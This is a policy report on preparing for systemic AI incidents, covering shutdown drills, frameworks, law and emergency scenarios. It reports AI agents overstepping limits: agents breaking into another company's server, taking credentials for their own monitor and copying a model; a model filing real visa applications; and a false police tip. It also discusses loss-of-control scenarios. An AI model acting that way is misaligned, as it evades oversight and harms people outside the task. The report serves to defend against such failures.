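Every large developer can presumably stop its own models, but in the July incident OpenAI took hours to begin a stop and days to find the last running version of the model. A joint standard should require developers to prove, before an emergency, that they can limit what an agent may do, suspend a whole type of activity, and stop every copy of a model they run, each within a stated time.

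Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends controlling where an AI system operates, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do with them. Developers can set these limits without first determining how capable the system is or what goals it might have, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. For example, if a hospital removes its agent's permission to send messages, the agent can no longer forward patient records but may still be able to sort appointments.

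None of these controls should depend on the model's cooperation. Several companies told NIST that agents need at least one fixed barrier outside the model, and other submissions cited attacks that got past models' own defences more than 90% of the time. The controls also need credentials that agents cannot access. Detection also needs to be fast, since Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anybody detects the danger.

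The developer would do most of the work of building these controls, but an outsider has to check them, and the developer cannot judge alone how quickly they must work. The developer would state how quickly its controls work and keep a list of everywhere the model runs. The cloud provider would independently count the machines involved. Regulators would find out from hospitals, banks and grid companies how long each could tolerate a faulty system and how long it could manage without one, and would reject times that are too slow. They would also specify which services must be warned before a drill. These arrangements do not settle who may legally order a real shutdown.

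A surprise drill is the best test of compliance. An outside examiner picks an agent, an activity or a little-used model, tells the staff on duty to stop it, and measures how long its network traffic takes to stop. The examiner then compares the developer's list with the cloud provider's count. If the developer lists 40 running copies and the provider sees 43 groups of machines doing similar work, three need an explanation. They may be harmless, but such a comparison could have helped OpenAI in July. The developer should send the regulator the times, the discrepancies and any failed shutdown attempts. The agencies also want a written shutdown policy, which is useful preparation but very weak evidence of compliance.

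Shutdown controls most often fail because a copy of the AI system is missing from the list or because no one on duty believes they have the authority to use them. The second cause is harder to find by inspecting equipment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A drill should therefore start with the most junior person who might receive the alert at night. If that person has to wake three executives before limiting one agent, the developer has failed the drill, even if the technical control works.

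If a control can stop a widely used model, attackers could use it to disrupt every hospital that relies on the model. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and the same rule would suit a complete shutdown. Two-person authorisation would be too slow for limiting a single agent, which one person should be able to do at any hour.

Developers may also object that examiners would learn trade secrets. Examiners rarely need to see how the model works, though, because most of the evidence concerns results, such as how long a stop took and whether anything kept running. Mitch and colleagues warn that mandatory regimes can encourage companies to do the minimum on a checklist. A surprise drill that tests results makes this harder.

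Small firms would need to prove much less. A start-up that rents a model from a large developer cannot stop the model and shouldn't have to show that it can. It should be able to list its agents, revoke their credentials and disconnect them from its customers' systems, and the developer would have to prove the rest. Saul advises every organisation to catalogue the accounts, keys and roles that its AI systems use, and a firm with a dozen agents could probably do this in an afternoon. A trade association for app makers warned NIST that guidance would shut small developers out if it assumed every company has the resources of a cloud giant.

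## Matching existing frameworks to those standards

Planners can take parts of these joint standards from published frameworks. The closest fit is the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the alternatives are older and more general. Nearly all of them cover how a single organisation should manage its own systems, so planners have to add the authorities' duties and the arrangements between companies.

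### The ten US practices by stage

Preparation covers practice 1, on technical controls, and practice 2, on staff readiness. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to restrict agents' network access, where possible to a list of approved addresses, and to route any access the task requires through a monitored gateway. Developers should also instruct each agent on its task and limits. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Clearer instructions might have prevented this, but a list of approved addresses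 would have blocked the real site however the model interpreted its instructions.

The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their environment, which is a sensible lesson from the open connection at Irregular. They also advise each developer to write a control policy that sets out its response to defined scenarios, and to build systems that enforce the policy automatically. Such a policy resembles a contingency plan for one company. Staff would know when to cut off an agent, but a hospital that relies on the same model might not learn of the decision until its own system stopped.

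Under practice 2, a developer sets indicators and severity scores for incidents, runs drills, brings in independent auditors and opens a channel for outsiders to report incidents. If OpenAI had had such a channel, Hugging Face could have reported the server name it had found without waiting for OpenAI to get in touch. Companies do all of this work, but in a joint version officials could contribute realistic attack scenarios for the drills and tell developers which essential services a shutdown would affect.

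Under practices 3 and 4, which cover detection, developers should watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work and are secure. According to Johnson, the agencies want security teams to assess the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the wider network, because each layer has its own ways to block access or reveal odd behaviour. This monitoring has to extend beyond hacking tests. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect it until late September. The authorities could help by sending the signs of one developer's incident to all the others, but voluntary guidance for companies does not commit the authorities to do so.

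The response stage consists of practice 5, on evidence, and practice 6, on stopping the activity. Under practice 5, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and keep logs that resist tampering. Altered logs are also a concern in ordinary break-ins, but here the agent may work inside the company that keeps them, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that monitored them. Under practice 6, companies should have a shutdown policy for when to take a model or a test offline. The company makes that decision, and the practices give officials who disagree no power to order a stop.

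Practice 7 concerns recovery, which here means checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work. Most emergency managers use the word differently, to mean that hospitals and power supplies are working again.

Practices 8 to 10 are for companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Officials have their clearest role here, because the guidance creates channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. The White House is building another channel. Its new Super Intelligence Force has told developers they "must immediately disclose" any incident with one of their models and promptly repair the damage. Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, is to design the procedure for reporting breaches, hacks and similar events. Hoefer thinks the two efforts cover different incidents, because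 the agencies deal only with agents that cross the limits set for them. But the July incident was both a control incident and a hack, so its developer might have had to report to four offices during an emergency. The single contact point proposed above for victims' queries could also take these reports.

It is also unclear how far the practices apply to organisations that merely use agents. Hale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the agencies had unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards especially in mind. In a press release, the NSA (2026) nevertheless urges every organisation that uses such AI to adopt the practices. A hospital could follow the advice on permissions, drills and reporting, but it could do nothing about an agent copying weights in a developer's data centre.

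NSA also describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the practices include actions that affect nobody outside the company. Planners should use the wider definition, because OpenAI could have read the press release's wording as excluding the activity its staff saw in June, when the agents were still inside its network.

The agencies leave two subjects to future work. The first is how to use AI systems to attack-test critical systems, such as a power grid's controls, without damaging them. For now, they advise using AI for such tests only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm a critical system. The second is a common set of severity scores. The agencies ask each company to score its own incidents (Practice 2), so two companies may rate similar incidents differently, and an official who receives both reports cannot tell which to deal with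 first. The agencies add that some practices may apply only above a certain severity, so a company that scores its incidents leniently could exempt itself from part of the guidance.

### What the other frameworks add

The practices take much of their structure from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a general guide to managing cyber risk that NIST published in 2024. The CSF groups its advice under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Many items in the practices cite a CSF code. For instance, the item on blocking or terminating an agent cites the code for containing an incident, so a bank that already checks itself against the CSF could add the AI item to an existing check.

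NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), applies the same six functions to incident response. It replaces a 2012 guide from a time when, they explain, incidents were relatively rare and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to finish. Sharing lessons early might have helped Irregular's other customers in July.

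The new guide no longer explains in detail how to handle an incident, because these methods change too often for a single document. Planners will need another source for a first-hour checklist. The guide's definition of a cybersecurity incident is still helpful because it includes violations of security and acceptable use policies. Many control incidents would meet that definition, so staff could start on them with procedures they already know.

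NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, covers harms that cybersecurity guides tend to leave out, such as unreliable or discriminatory output. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for deactivating AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and that they have contingency processes in case a high-risk AI system from another supplier fails. The second provision is unusual because it covers organisations that depend on someone else's model, but it is only one sentence long, and organisations have to work out the contingency process themselves.

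NIST's security overlays for AI should provide more specific material. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adjusts them to a particular use. The plan NIST announced in August 2025 included overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An auditor would probably find these more useful than the Risk Management Framework, because a control can be precise enough to pass or fail. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released in November, open for comment until 18 December, would help more modestly by giving common names to attacks on AI agents and the defences against them. Without common names, two companies facing the same attack may take a while to realise that they share a problem.

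CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (January 2025) sets out what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA does with the information. It is one of the few documents here that gives both companies and government a role, and its checklists would be a good starting point for a protocol. Its main limitation is its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, which Raunak and Cihon also use. The definition fits an attacker who poisons a model's training data much better than an agent that exceeds its limits unprompted.

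The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its AI Incident Response Framework in late 2025. The framework focuses on responders inside a company and adapts the usual stages of incident response to AI. It specifies which evidence to collect, such as prompts, tool use and changes to an agent's memory, and includes playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection. A security team could use much of it immediately.

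An advantage of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is that independent auditors can certify organisations against it. It requires a system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. It also lists controls, such as event logs and a plan for telling users about incidents, which an organisation may leave out if it can justify doing so. Certification is decent evidence that an organisation has procedures and follows them, but poor evidence that its night shift could stop an agent in ten minutes, because the standard sets no such target.

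The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers more for protecting model weights than any of these. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, applies to developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups not working for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's Level 3, so a developer could comply without being able to stop a leading state's hackers. The measures it lists also address models that might copy themselves or carry out sabotage. Signatories promise to report serious incidents within set deadlines.

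The table rates how directly each framework could supply a joint standard. "Strong" means that a planner could adopt much of the framework's text, "partial" means that the framework covers the subject only in general terms or in part, and "little" means that the planner would have to start elsewhere. The ratings are judgements made for this report.

| Framework | Security | Monitoring | Control | Reporting | Continuity of services |
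|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US practices | Partial: contains agents, less on spies | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little |
| CSF 2.0 and SP 800-61r3 | Strong, but not specific to AI | Strong, but not specific to AI | Partial | Partial | Partial: restoring operations after an attack |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | Partial: responsibility for deactivation | Partial | Partial: failure of a supplier's AI |
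| NIST overlays for AI | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial, from the general catalogue |
| CISA playbook | Little | Partial: what to share | Little | Strong for attacks on AI | Little |
| Coalition for Secure AI framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | Partial: event logs | Little | Partial | Little |
| EU code of practice | Strong up to about Level 3 | Strong | Partial | Strong | Little |

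Existing frameworks are weakest on continuity. A developer can follow all ten US practices, stop a faulty agent within minutes and still leave a hospital with no way to schedule operations. Developers' own safety policies have a similar gap. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, found that the core of these policies maps onto the prevention and monitoring phases of China's four-phase emergency response framework, which suggests that they offer much less for the phases after an emergency has begun. The approach to AI incidents published by Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) is a partial exception because its aims include business continuity. Planners will mostly have to borrow from other fields, such as emergency management and financial resilience regulation.

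The other gap is that existing frameworks rarely require both a measurable result and an official with a defined task. The joint standards proposed above for security, monitoring and control each require both. The table doesn't show this gap because it affects almost every row. For security, a planner could start from the EU code and add a test in which a government team tries to steal the weights. For monitoring, the US practices and the CISA playbook describe most of the necessary records and messages, but the planner would have to add the one-hour deadline for answering a victim and a contact point that confirms who the victim is. For control, the US practices already call for rapid shutdown mechanisms, drills and outside auditors, which a surprise drill run by an outside examiner would combine.

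### NIST's two workstreams

NIST plans to fill some of these gaps. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, practices and equipment suited to AI, including "fly-away kits", portable toolkits that responders take to a victim's site. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon announced that NIST would begin with two workstreams. One will update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI systems, and the other will produce recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

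If an attacker corrupts the data that a grid company uses to train its forecasting model, the incident belongs to the workstream on attacks. If the model misjudges demand on an unusually cold day and the company buys too little power, the incident belongs to the workstream on misuse and malfunction. The split makes sense for writing guidance, because security teams already have mature practices for attacks and nothing comparable for malfunctions. Responders should still leave the classification until later, since the grid company would see the same power shortage in both cases.

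More than 400 people attended the May workshop where NIST presented this plan. A November bulletin announcing NIST's report on the event, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes the update to SP 800-61, new resources for developers, evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibilities is the most pressing of these for joint planning. Suppose a bank rents an agent from a software firm that built it on a large developer's model. If the agent starts making unauthorised payments, each of the three could assume that another is investigating. NIST's guidance may eventually settle who is responsible, but contracts and contingency plans need to do so sooner.

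### Voluntary practices or binding rules

The US frameworks described above are voluntary for private companies. Nelson and colleagues, for example, note that organisations outside government may use the incident guide voluntarily. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure sounds stricter, but it is unclear what legal force a task force's "must" has.

Voluntary guidance suits a field in which the methods change every few months. The agencies published theirs only three months after the July incident, and they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. Legislation is much slower. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. More than four years later, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the act was expected to move forward soon but that key details remained uncertain.

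Joint standards mainly protect people other than the developers, so developers have little commercial reason to adopt them voluntarily. Voluntary adoption also tends to be uneven. If five developers adopt a standard and the sixth does not, a hospital that uses the sixth developer's model gains very little.

#### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new legislation can fairly argue that existing law covers much of the problem. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent can sue the developer for negligence. Financial and health regulators supervise many of the organisations that a systemic failure would harm, and the EU and some US states have set reporting deadlines for developers. A new statute could duplicate these rules, or require a technical approach that is out of date within a year.

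Most of this law takes effect only after the harm. A court can award damages to a hospital, but it will not usually make a developer rehearse a shutdown. The threat of damages should encourage some preparation, but losses across thousands of organisations could exceed everything the developer owns, which would weaken that incentive. Criminal law is an even poorer fit, because the main US statute on computer intrusion applies to people who intentionally access a system without authorisation, and in July nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. A bank regulator can require banks to have a fallback, but it may have no power over the developer whose model they all use. Existing law can therefore compensate the victims of a limited incident reasonably well, but it does much less to prepare for a systemic one.

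#### Incentives and legal protection

Industry groups often prefer incentives to penalties. Their case is strongest for sharing information, because a company that reports a problem takes on legal risk while other companies get most of the benefit. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, that leading associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of cyber threats in the approved way. CISA's playbook relies on these protections, and without them a company's lawyers would probably be much more reluctant to let the company take part.

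Renewing the law would be worthwhile, but Congress wrote it for threats to computer systems and the information on them. It would probably cover a report about an agent that broke into a server. It less clearly protects a company that reports an agent for using legitimate access to file visa applications or make an unauthorised payment. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the protection to reports of control incidents and near-misses.

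Hoefer identifies a related difficulty with detailed, candid incident reports, which may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these facts to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew. Companies may therefore write vague reports or avoid investigating too closely. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that reporting regimes include near-misses and encourage early, candid reports. This is hard to reconcile with using every report as evidence against the company that wrote it.

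Aviation offers a workable compromise. In the United States, parties to a damages suit may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, although they can obtain many of the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would protect a company's analysis of why its controls failed, but victims could still use logs and testimony to prove the failure. Full immunity in return for a report would go too far, because a careless developer could then escape liability by reporting the failure promptly.

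Insurance could provide a further incentive. Once insurers have enough incident reports to tell which controls reduce losses, they could charge less to companies that use them. Lower premiums would do little to prevent the largest failures, which insurers may refuse to cover, but they could motivate the many firms that build products on other companies' models.

#### Procurement conditions and law

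Government purchasing is probably the fastest way to give a voluntary standard some force. An agency could buy AI services only from developers that list every running copy of their models, answer queries from verified victims and pass a surprise shutdown drill. Defence contracts provide a precedent. For years, the US Defense Department required contractors with sensitive information to meet a NIST security standard but relied largely on their own assurances. In November 2025, it began phasing in a certification scheme that requires outside assessments for many of them. A procurement condition for AI should require outside assessments from the start.

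A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore procurement conditions, as can anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model. Small developers may be unable to afford an assessment for one modest contract, so the government would need to pay for some assessments. Procurement also gives officials a lot of informal power over a few companies, and they could use a safety requirement to punish a company they dislike. To guard against this, they should publish the conditions and apply them to every bidder.

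The EU combines voluntary and binding elements differently. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to meet those duties. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still had to comply with the Act in another way. This arrangement lets officials and companies revise the technical details without another parliamentary vote. Other governments may move in the same direction. Zhang and Kodama see China, the EU and US states beginning to converge on using developers' safety policies, and recommend that Chinese regulators require both these policies and evaluations for catastrophic risk.

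A similar division would suit the joint standards. The law would need to impose only a few duties, such as reporting incidents, answering verified victims, keeping an inventory of running models and passing an independent shutdown drill. It should also require the authorities to staff the contact point at all hours and pass on warnings within a set time. NIST and industry could keep the methods in voluntary guidance and update them as needed. Because legislation may take years, agencies could write the same duties into contracts now, which would also show whether the deadlines are realistic before Congress makes them compulsory.

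## Choosing scenarios and assigning roles in a joint plan

A law or contract can require a developer to answer a victim's query or pass a shutdown drill, but planners still have to decide, before a shared model fails, which services take priority, who may switch the model off and who tells the public. They can settle these questions by working through a few scenarios. Responders on a night shift will not search through thirty, and a single scenario would leave them unprepared for other types of failure.

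### Finding scenarios

The quickest way to choose scenarios is to ask experts which risks are worst. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* describes a survey in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts to rate the likely harm from 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. The top three were cyberattacks and weapons development, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. The experts gave each a 30–50% chance of a severe outcome or worse, with "severe" defined as large-scale loss of life or at least $100 million in losses.

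The ranking is more useful than the probabilities. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 70%. The experts may have thought the risks overlap heavily, or they may have struggled with small probabilities, as most people do.

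A ranking also doesn't provide a scenario to plan for. Competition between companies is a condition rather than an event, so planners can't write a first-hour checklist for it. An outage at a shared supplier isn't in the top three, although three chatbots failed on the same morning in September.

A more laborious method starts from the losses people want to avoid and works backwards. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence do this with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for harmful interactions between parts of a system as well as broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains its four stages. Suppose ambulance services in several regions use an AI agent to rank emergency calls and assign ambulances. They buy the agent from a software firm, which built it on a large developer's model.

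1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is that patients die because help comes late. The hazard, meaning the state of the system that could lead to this loss, is that dispatchers cannot send a suitable ambulance in time. Turning the hazard round gives a rule for the plan: dispatchers must always be able to send one.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The developer can stop the model or restore an earlier version, the software firm can change the agent's settings, and dispatchers can overrule the agent. The drawing also includes the information that comes back to each of them. In this case, it might reveal that dispatchers can report a fault only to the software firm's help desk, which closes at six.
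3. **Ask how each action could be unsafe.** STPA uses the same four possibilities for every action. For "the developer stops the model", they are:
   - The developer doesn't stop it, and ambulances keep going to the wrong addresses.
   - The developer stops a model that was working properly, because of a false report.
   - The developer stops it too late, or before dispatchers have switched to radio and paper.
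   - The developer restarts it before fixing the fault, or leaves it off for days after the repair while dispatchers become exhausted.
4. **Work out why that would happen.** The developer might stop the model too early because its customer list contains only the software firm and no ambulance services. The plan should therefore require the software firm to supply emergency numbers for every dispatch centre.

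An expert ranking would not have revealed that the help desk closes at six. There is some evidence that the method works. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and reliability engineering at Google is very different from a national emergency. The method also produces a lot of material. Mylius's demonstration started from 18 hazards for one AI agent inside one company.

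Planners can also begin with what responders must be able to do, whatever the cause. Responders might need to reach one another when the usual network is down, isolate a system, run a service by hand and give the public instructions. This approach suits AI failures because investigators may not know the cause for days, as in July. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends a related technique called robust decision making, in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for actions that work in many of them. Starting from capabilities can leave a plan vague, since "we can isolate a system" means little until somebody specifies which system and how fast.

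The methods work best together. Planners can take threats and sectors from the expert ranking, work backwards from the worst losses in those sectors, and check whether the abilities they listed would also help in a scenario that nobody chose.

### A set of four scenarios

Each scenario should require a decision that the others do not. If two scenarios lead the same people to take the same steps in the first hour, planners can drop one of them. The following set covers all three types of systemic failure.

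| Scenario | Type | Hardest decision | First to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers' models go offline together for a day | Fault or outage | Which services get the remaining computing capacity and trained staff | Operators of essential services |
| An update makes a shared model give ambulance dispatchers wrong answers | Fault or outage | Whether to withdraw a version that still works for most customers | Dispatchers, then the developer |
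| A state's hackers use accounts at several AI companies to attack power companies | Attack | Whether to block the accounts at once or watch them to learn more | Developers and the security agency |
| Agents copy a model onto machines at several cloud providers | Loss of control | Whether to cut off machines that also run unrelated services | Cloud providers |

For the fourth scenario, joint plans should deal mainly with "bounded" loss of control, where containment is difficult and costly but still possible. This is the middle of three degrees of severity that Apollo Research used to sort the outcomes of 12 loss-of-control scenarios, which it extracted from a review of 130 works. The mildest degree, "deviation", falls below the threshold for economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. The most severe, "strict" loss of control, means human extinction, so nobody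 would be left to carry out a plan. Mengesha suggests a realistic complication in which a model has copied itself out of its developer's systems but failed to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is.

Planners could write up each scenario using the five steps that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used for the US federal government: identify a threat, describe a plausible course of events, list ways to detect it, list ways to prevent it or respond, and record the gaps. The last step is the most valuable, because people can fix a gap such as a missing phone number the same week. The paper's three scenarios were a loss of control, the theft of a model by a foreign state, and the use of a model to develop biological weapons. A national planner might add theft to the four scenarios above, since nobody can switch off a stolen copy. The paper doesn't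 include an ordinary outage, so planners who used only its scenarios would be unprepared for the most common failure.

### Who leads and who decides

Researchers disagree about which public body should be in charge. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, the lead US agency for AI risks. Wasil and colleagues would create a new AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Chatham House, a British research institute, would give national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises.

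All three proposals would put technical experts close to the decisions, which makes sense when responders need to find out whether an agent is still running. But CAISI doesn't manage ambulances or know which hospitals have spare beds. A joint plan therefore needs two leads working at once, one for the AI system and one for the people who depend on it. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Phase | Who leads | What the lead may do without consulting anyone | Who takes over | Who speaks to the public |
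|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | The duty manager who notices the problem | Limit one agent, switch their own service to its fallback, call the other parties | Next person on the rota | The operator, if people are in danger |
| Containing the failure | Developer's incident lead, with advice from technical officials | Withdraw an agent's tools, halt an update, block an account | Named deputy at the developer | Developer, on the state of its system |
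| Protecting services | Emergency manager | Set priorities, move staff and supplies | Emergency manager of a neighbouring region | Emergency manager, on what people should do |
| Recovery | Each operator, with its regulator | Keep its own service on the fallback | Named deputy at the operator | Regulator, on whether the service is safe |

A plan with two leads needs a rule for when they disagree. The developer may want to stop a model immediately while the emergency manager needs twenty minutes to prepare hospitals. A workable rule is that the developer stops the model at once if the failure is spreading or the model is doing more harm than its absence would, and otherwise waits for a period both sides agreed on in advance. The emergency manager may have no legal power to enforce this, so the rule should be written into contracts.

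People should be able to act alone when a step is quick to reverse. Switching a dispatch centre to radio for ten minutes does little harm if the alarm is false. But stopping a model everywhere should require two people, under the rule proposed above for complete shutdowns.

The plan should name posts rather than individuals, with at least two deputies for each. Authority should pass to the next person after a fixed time without an answer, such as five minutes, because a junior employee may otherwise keep ringing an executive who is on a plane. The phone numbers have to be on paper or on a separate system, because the failure may also take down the company's messaging software. Chatham House recommends giving governments emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to courts and strict transparency. This would save time, but a badly chosen condition could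 give officials wide powers because of a false alarm, so automatic powers should be narrow and expire within days.

The plan should also assign responsibility for public statements. People mainly want to know whether to keep calling the emergency number, and the emergency manager should tell them. Nobody should name a culprit until the developer and the security agency have compared evidence, because an early accusation against a foreign state would be hard to withdraw. Chatham House notes that contested accounts of the origin of COVID-19 contributed to division and conspiracy theories.

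### A one-page sample plan

The sample below uses the ambulance scenario. Its times are illustrative, and a planner would have to measure how long dispatchers take to switch.

**Scenario:** An update to a shared model makes dispatch agents choose wrong addresses or rank urgent calls too low.

**Trigger:** Two dispatch centres report such errors within 30 minutes, or one centre reports harm to a patient.

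**Leads:** The developer's incident lead for the model; the regional emergency manager for ambulances.

| Minutes after trigger | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Dispatch duty manager | Switch to radio and paper without asking permission. Phone the authority's contact point. |
| 5–10 | Contact point | Confirm who is calling. Put the developer, software firm and emergency manager on one call. Warn every other centre that uses the agent. |
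| 10–20 | Developer's incident lead | Halt the update, save the logs, and tell the call whether an earlier version is ready. |
| 10–20 | Other dispatch centres | Switch to radio and paper, and confirm. |
| 20–30 | Developer's incident lead | Restore the earlier version once every centre has confirmed, or at minute 30 regardless. |
| By 30 | Emergency manager | Borrow dispatchers and crews. Tell the public to keep calling the usual number. |
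| By 60 | Both leads | Find out whether hospitals or other services use the same version, and warn them. |

**If someone doesn't answer:** After five minutes, the caller phones the deputy, who has the same powers.

**End:** Each centre returns to the agent only after checking it against recorded calls. The plan closes when the last centre has done so.

The first entry is the riskiest because it assumes that enough people still know how to dispatch ambulances by hand. The thirty-minute limit protects patients from a faulty model when one slow centre fails to confirm, but that centre might lose its agent before it is ready.

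### What the published designs offer

None of the main published proposals is a finished plan, and each is strongest on a different part of one.

| Design | What a planner can take from it | What the planner must add |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND, 2025) | Recommendations for detection, escalation and containment, most of them addressed to a named group | Thresholds, times and named posts |
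| Apollo Research (2025) | Degrees of severity; a way to judge risk from where a system runs and what it may do | A sequence of actions and the people to take them |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | A method for writing scenarios; sources of information inside AI companies | Ordinary faults and the role of operators |
| Egan and colleagues (CNAS, 2025) | A lead agency, joint exercises and reviews after incidents | Roles for hospitals, power companies and other operators |
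| China's emergency system | Phases and severity levels that officials already use for other disasters | Detailed technical steps for the most severe failures |

The proposals overlap most on how officials get information from inside AI companies. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview developers' employees regularly and to place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do. Either proposal might have alerted officials to the warnings inside OpenAI before July. Inspectors would see more than interviewers, but they would cost more and could come to share the company's view of its risks.

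Egan and colleagues focus on helping government act quickly. They recommend contingency planning for risk scenarios and a working group led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. They also recommend involving AI companies in updating CISA's incident response playbooks. This could be their most practical suggestion for joint planning, because the playbooks already exist and responders know them.

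China has the most formal structure. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, response and rescue, and rebuilding. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for providers of generative AI services, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and measures for each phase.

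This arrangement helps because a city official who has handled a flood already knows the phases. But listing a risk doesn't prove that anybody has prepared for it. Zhang and colleagues found that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and that much technical work remains.

A wider comparison suggests that few countries are ready. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents, coordinating in emergencies, restoring systems and reviewing what happened. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises.

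These figures may be too low or too high. The assessors, who worked mainly at Chinese institutions, used public information up to 31 August 2026, so they could have missed secret plans. They also combined emergency response, recovery and review in one indicator. A country could score well for good documents it had never tried out.

Other fields offer better, though indirect, evidence on what works. Mengesha points to three arrangements: US agencies that each convene the companies in one sector, international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks by a deadline, and a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents. All three settle in advance who contacts whom and in what terms. AI planners have less time to learn by trial and error. AI incidents also cross sectors more easily, so a plan organised around one sector's agency may miss part of the failure.

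### Do company safety policies assume that prevention will succeed?

Leading developers publish safety policies that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Mengesha argues that these policies rest on an implicit assumption that prevention will work, when even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail. For example, if each of 100 model releases had a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one. Yet a company that prepares for failure bears the cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit, so companies prepare too little, and the people who have to cooperate when a failure happens will be discussing it for the first time.

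Developers plan for some failures, so it is too strong to say that they assume success. Mengesha finds that their policies include monitoring after release, named decision-making bodies and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. Companies also have incident procedures outside these policies, and in July OpenAI's responders revoked credentials and rebuilt a compromised service.

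The evidence supports a narrower version of the argument, that the policies deal with decisions inside one company and rarely with what a hospital, cloud provider or official should do next. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the policies match only the first two of China's four phases. Gruetzemacher wrote a framework for what to do after control is lost because, he notes, researchers have neglected the later phases too. Even so, Mengesha accepts that prevention offers the greatest expected benefit against existential risks, and a company with limited staff could reasonably assign most of them to it.

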